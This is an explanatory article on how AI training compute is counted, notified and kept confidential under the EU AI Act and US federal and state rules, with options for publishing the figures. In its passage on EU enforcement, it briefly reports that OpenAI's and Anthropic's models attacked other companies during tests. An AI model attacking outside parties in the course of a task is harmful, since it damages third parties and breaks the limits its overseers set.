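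The notification should give the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain the estimate. Since developers reserve chips in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate the total before they start the main pretraining run. The Commission could then know about a large run months before the developer announces the model. A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. In that case, the Commission strongly advises it to submit details such as the number of parameters and training examples, which would let the Commission check the total itself.

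Models that were already on the European market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension can also cover later releases, because the guidelines treat everything a company builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. If SemiAnalysis is right that GPT-5 uses GPT-4o's base, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 qualifies for the extension. Outsiders can't assess that argument without knowing which base OpenAI used, and OpenAI may have notified the Commission anyway.

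### Which operations count in Europe

For the 10²³ threshold, developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions under the guidelines.

| Computation | EU, 10²⁵ threshold | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL | Counted | Counted |
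| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Counted | Not counted |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Not counted |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Not counted |
| Exploratory experiments | Not counted | Not counted |

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 1 × 10²⁴ for post-training and 2.5 × 10²⁴ to generate private training data, most of which it discards. Its total under the European rules is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it has to notify the Commission. Epoch AI's rules leave out the data generation, which brings the total down to 8 × 10²⁴, below the notification threshold. An outside analyst who knew all three figures exactly but added them up by Epoch's rules would wrongly conclude that the developer didn't have to notify the Commission.

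The exception for public data also gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. If the developer in this example did so, its legal total would drop to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the model would be just as capable. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. Distillation leaves a larger gap, because a developer could train a teacher model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without counting any of that compute toward the student's total.

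Developers may count operations from the model's design or from chip time, counting every operation equally regardless of number format. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgement. A developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵ without breaking the accuracy rule. Under the guidelines, developers below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute, since later training can take a model over the threshold.

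Secrecy also makes the rules harder for companies that modify other developers' models. Such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, but it often can't find out how much compute that was. If it can't estimate the amount either, the guidelines let it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, this substitute limit is a tenth of the one that would apply if the developer had published its compute.

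### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Amendments passed that summer delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties on general-purpose models remained in force, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

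The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models attacked other companies during tests.

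The reported subjects of these requests did not include compute. The AI Office can ask about compute because its powers cover the technical documentation, and it can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information. It is less clear whether the office has enough staff to check the answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

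The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. In late October 2026, the Commission's page on that article linked to no such list, and no notified compute figure appears to be public. The list does not have to include compute, and a listed model may have used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it considers the model equally capable.

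The threshold may also change. The European Commission says the threshold is "currently under review", and the Commission can raise it without a new law. Based on Anthropic's statement, if the new threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would probably fall below it. The Commission would then receive fewer compute figures, unless it also changed the notification rules.

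### Federal and state rules in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to tell the federal government, but not the public, about their training activities and security measures, who held the model weights, and how the model did in safety tests. Epoch AI notes that this order, unlike the European rules, left synthetic data out of the compute count.

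The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, but it didn't specify a number format. At 16-bit peak speed, reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s, so xAI's original cluster of 100,000 would have been just below it. At 8-bit peak speed, the same cluster would have been at almost twice the threshold.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Earlier that month, xAI had finished pretraining Grok-3, which probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. So the federal rule ended just as the largest training runs were starting to reach its threshold.

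California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other substantial changes, but the law doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it, covering topics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these documents has to state the model's training compute.

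New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, with the same compute threshold and revenue test for large developers. The Act doesn't require those developers to publish a compute figure either.

If a developer publishes a report and says that SB 53 required it, the model must have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But developers often publish similar documents voluntarily, so outsiders can't infer anything about compute from a report without that statement. The absence of a report is equally hard to interpret for a model such as GPT-4.5, whose compute is below the threshold when estimated from benchmarks but above it when estimated from hardware.

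### Why outsiders cannot check compliance

Suppose an analyst estimates that a model sold in Europe took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is within a factor of three, or between 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10²⁵. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 37 percent chance that the model passed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and its developer had to notify the Commission. Inflection AI's statement about Inflection-2.5 implied a similar amount of compute, 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

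If no public list includes the model, several explanations remain possible:

- The developer used less than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- It notified the Commission, which has not published the name.
- It persuaded the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced.
- It should have notified the Commission but didn't.

The Commission can tell the first three apart from its own files. It may have trouble identifying the fourth, because a developer that never reported its model has given it no figure to check. If the Commission relies on outside estimates to find such a developer, it faces the same factor-of-three uncertainty as everyone else. It can demand the developer's records, but it needs a reason to do so first.

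With an error of that size, an analyst would need an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to be 95 percent confident that a model had crossed the threshold. Only 11 of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list are above that level. A developer with an error of 30 percent could be sure with an estimate of about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The same secrecy affects forecasters. The Commission may know the size of training runs that are still under way, while the public list of the largest models stops in mid-2025. An official forecast based on notifications could therefore be much better than an independent one, but independent researchers could not test it.

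### The case for and against publishing the figures

Publication would make false reports easier to catch. A rival or an outside analyst could compare a developer's figure with its known chips and spending, and an employee could recognize a wrong number. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about training data. Outsiders can rarely verify a company's claims about its data by examining the finished model. Challenges may therefore have to come from people who know a claim is wrong, such as data workers and suppliers, and they can't challenge a claim that only the regulator has seen.

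Forecasters would gain the most from publication. Compute figures for OpenAI's base models would help them separate the effects of more compute from those of better methods, and published totals could cover the 19 closed models in Costa's audit that had no estimate. Researchers could also test the imputation method on the closed models it was designed for.

Companies can reasonably call their training compute a trade secret, and the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. A rival could use the total to estimate the developer's efficiency and the cost of catching up. This concern is strongest before release, when a notification would reveal the developer's plans. It is weaker once the model is on sale, because the total reveals how much compute the developer used but not its methods. Meta and DeepSeek published enough to establish their totals and continued to compete.

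Safety advocates may worry that publishing compute totals would encourage a race to build larger models. Secrecy can also encourage a race if companies overestimate each other's training runs, as McCandlish says people do with Anthropic's. There is too little evidence to tell which effect would be larger.

Published figures could also look more precise than they are. Under the European rules, a developer can report 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true value is anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵. That is still much more accurate than the outside estimates forecasters use now, so it is a weak reason to withhold the number. Mixing definitions would cause more trouble. In the earlier example, the European total was 31 percent higher than Epoch AI's for the same model, so a database that switched from Epoch AI's definition to the European one would show growth that never happened. Regulators could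 prevent this by publishing separate figures for pretraining, post-training and synthetic data.

Shen and colleagues warn that disclosure rules often fail because lawmakers don't match the required information to a purpose, don't enforce accuracy, or assume that people will act on what they read. The first two problems apply to compute. For example, a yes-or-no answer is enough to show whether a law covers a model, but a study of efficiency needs the total compute and a description of what it includes. The third problem matters less, because forecasters already use much worse figures and would use better ones.

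### Ranges, delayed release and audits

Regulators could release some of this information without publishing every total immediately.

| Option | What outsiders would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| List of notified models | Which models the developer or the Commission placed under the stricter rules | How much compute each one used |
| Range at release | Approximate size and long-term growth | Small differences between models |
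| Exact figure after a delay | Past growth, and how accurate old estimates were | The current frontier |
| Confidential audit | Whether an auditor accepted the developer's count | The figure itself |

Suppose a regulator published compute in bands about a factor of three wide, such as 1 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold a year for three years, an analyst using the middle of each band would estimate growth of between 3.5 and 7.2 times a year. Over six years, the estimate would fall between 4.2 and 6.0 times a year. Forecasters could measure long trends quite well, while a rival would learn a developer's compute only to within a factor of three. Bands would be less useful for checking compliance unless the legal threshold were also the edge of a band.

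If developers published exact compute figures one year after each model's release, forecasters in December 2026 would have figures for GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. They could check whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but they would have to wait until September 2027 for GPT-6 Astra's figure. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest training run with a published figure would be about a fifth the size of the largest new one, but the measured growth rate could still be accurate. The delay would protect developers' current plans, but it would also postpone any public check on compliance.

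In a confidential audit, an auditor could compare a developer's compute count with its training records and tell the public only whether the model was above the threshold. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, as they do with METR's findings on Anthropic. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, considers how to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. Undeclared runs are harder to verify. At 40 percent utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, and all the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could provide that in six hours. An auditor who saw only the company's total chip use for the year would not notice a run of that size, and would need records of individual training jobs.

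These options can work together. A regulator could publish a range when a model is released and the exact figure a year later, and an auditor could check both. Forecasters would get most of what they need, and developers could keep their plans for unreleased models private.
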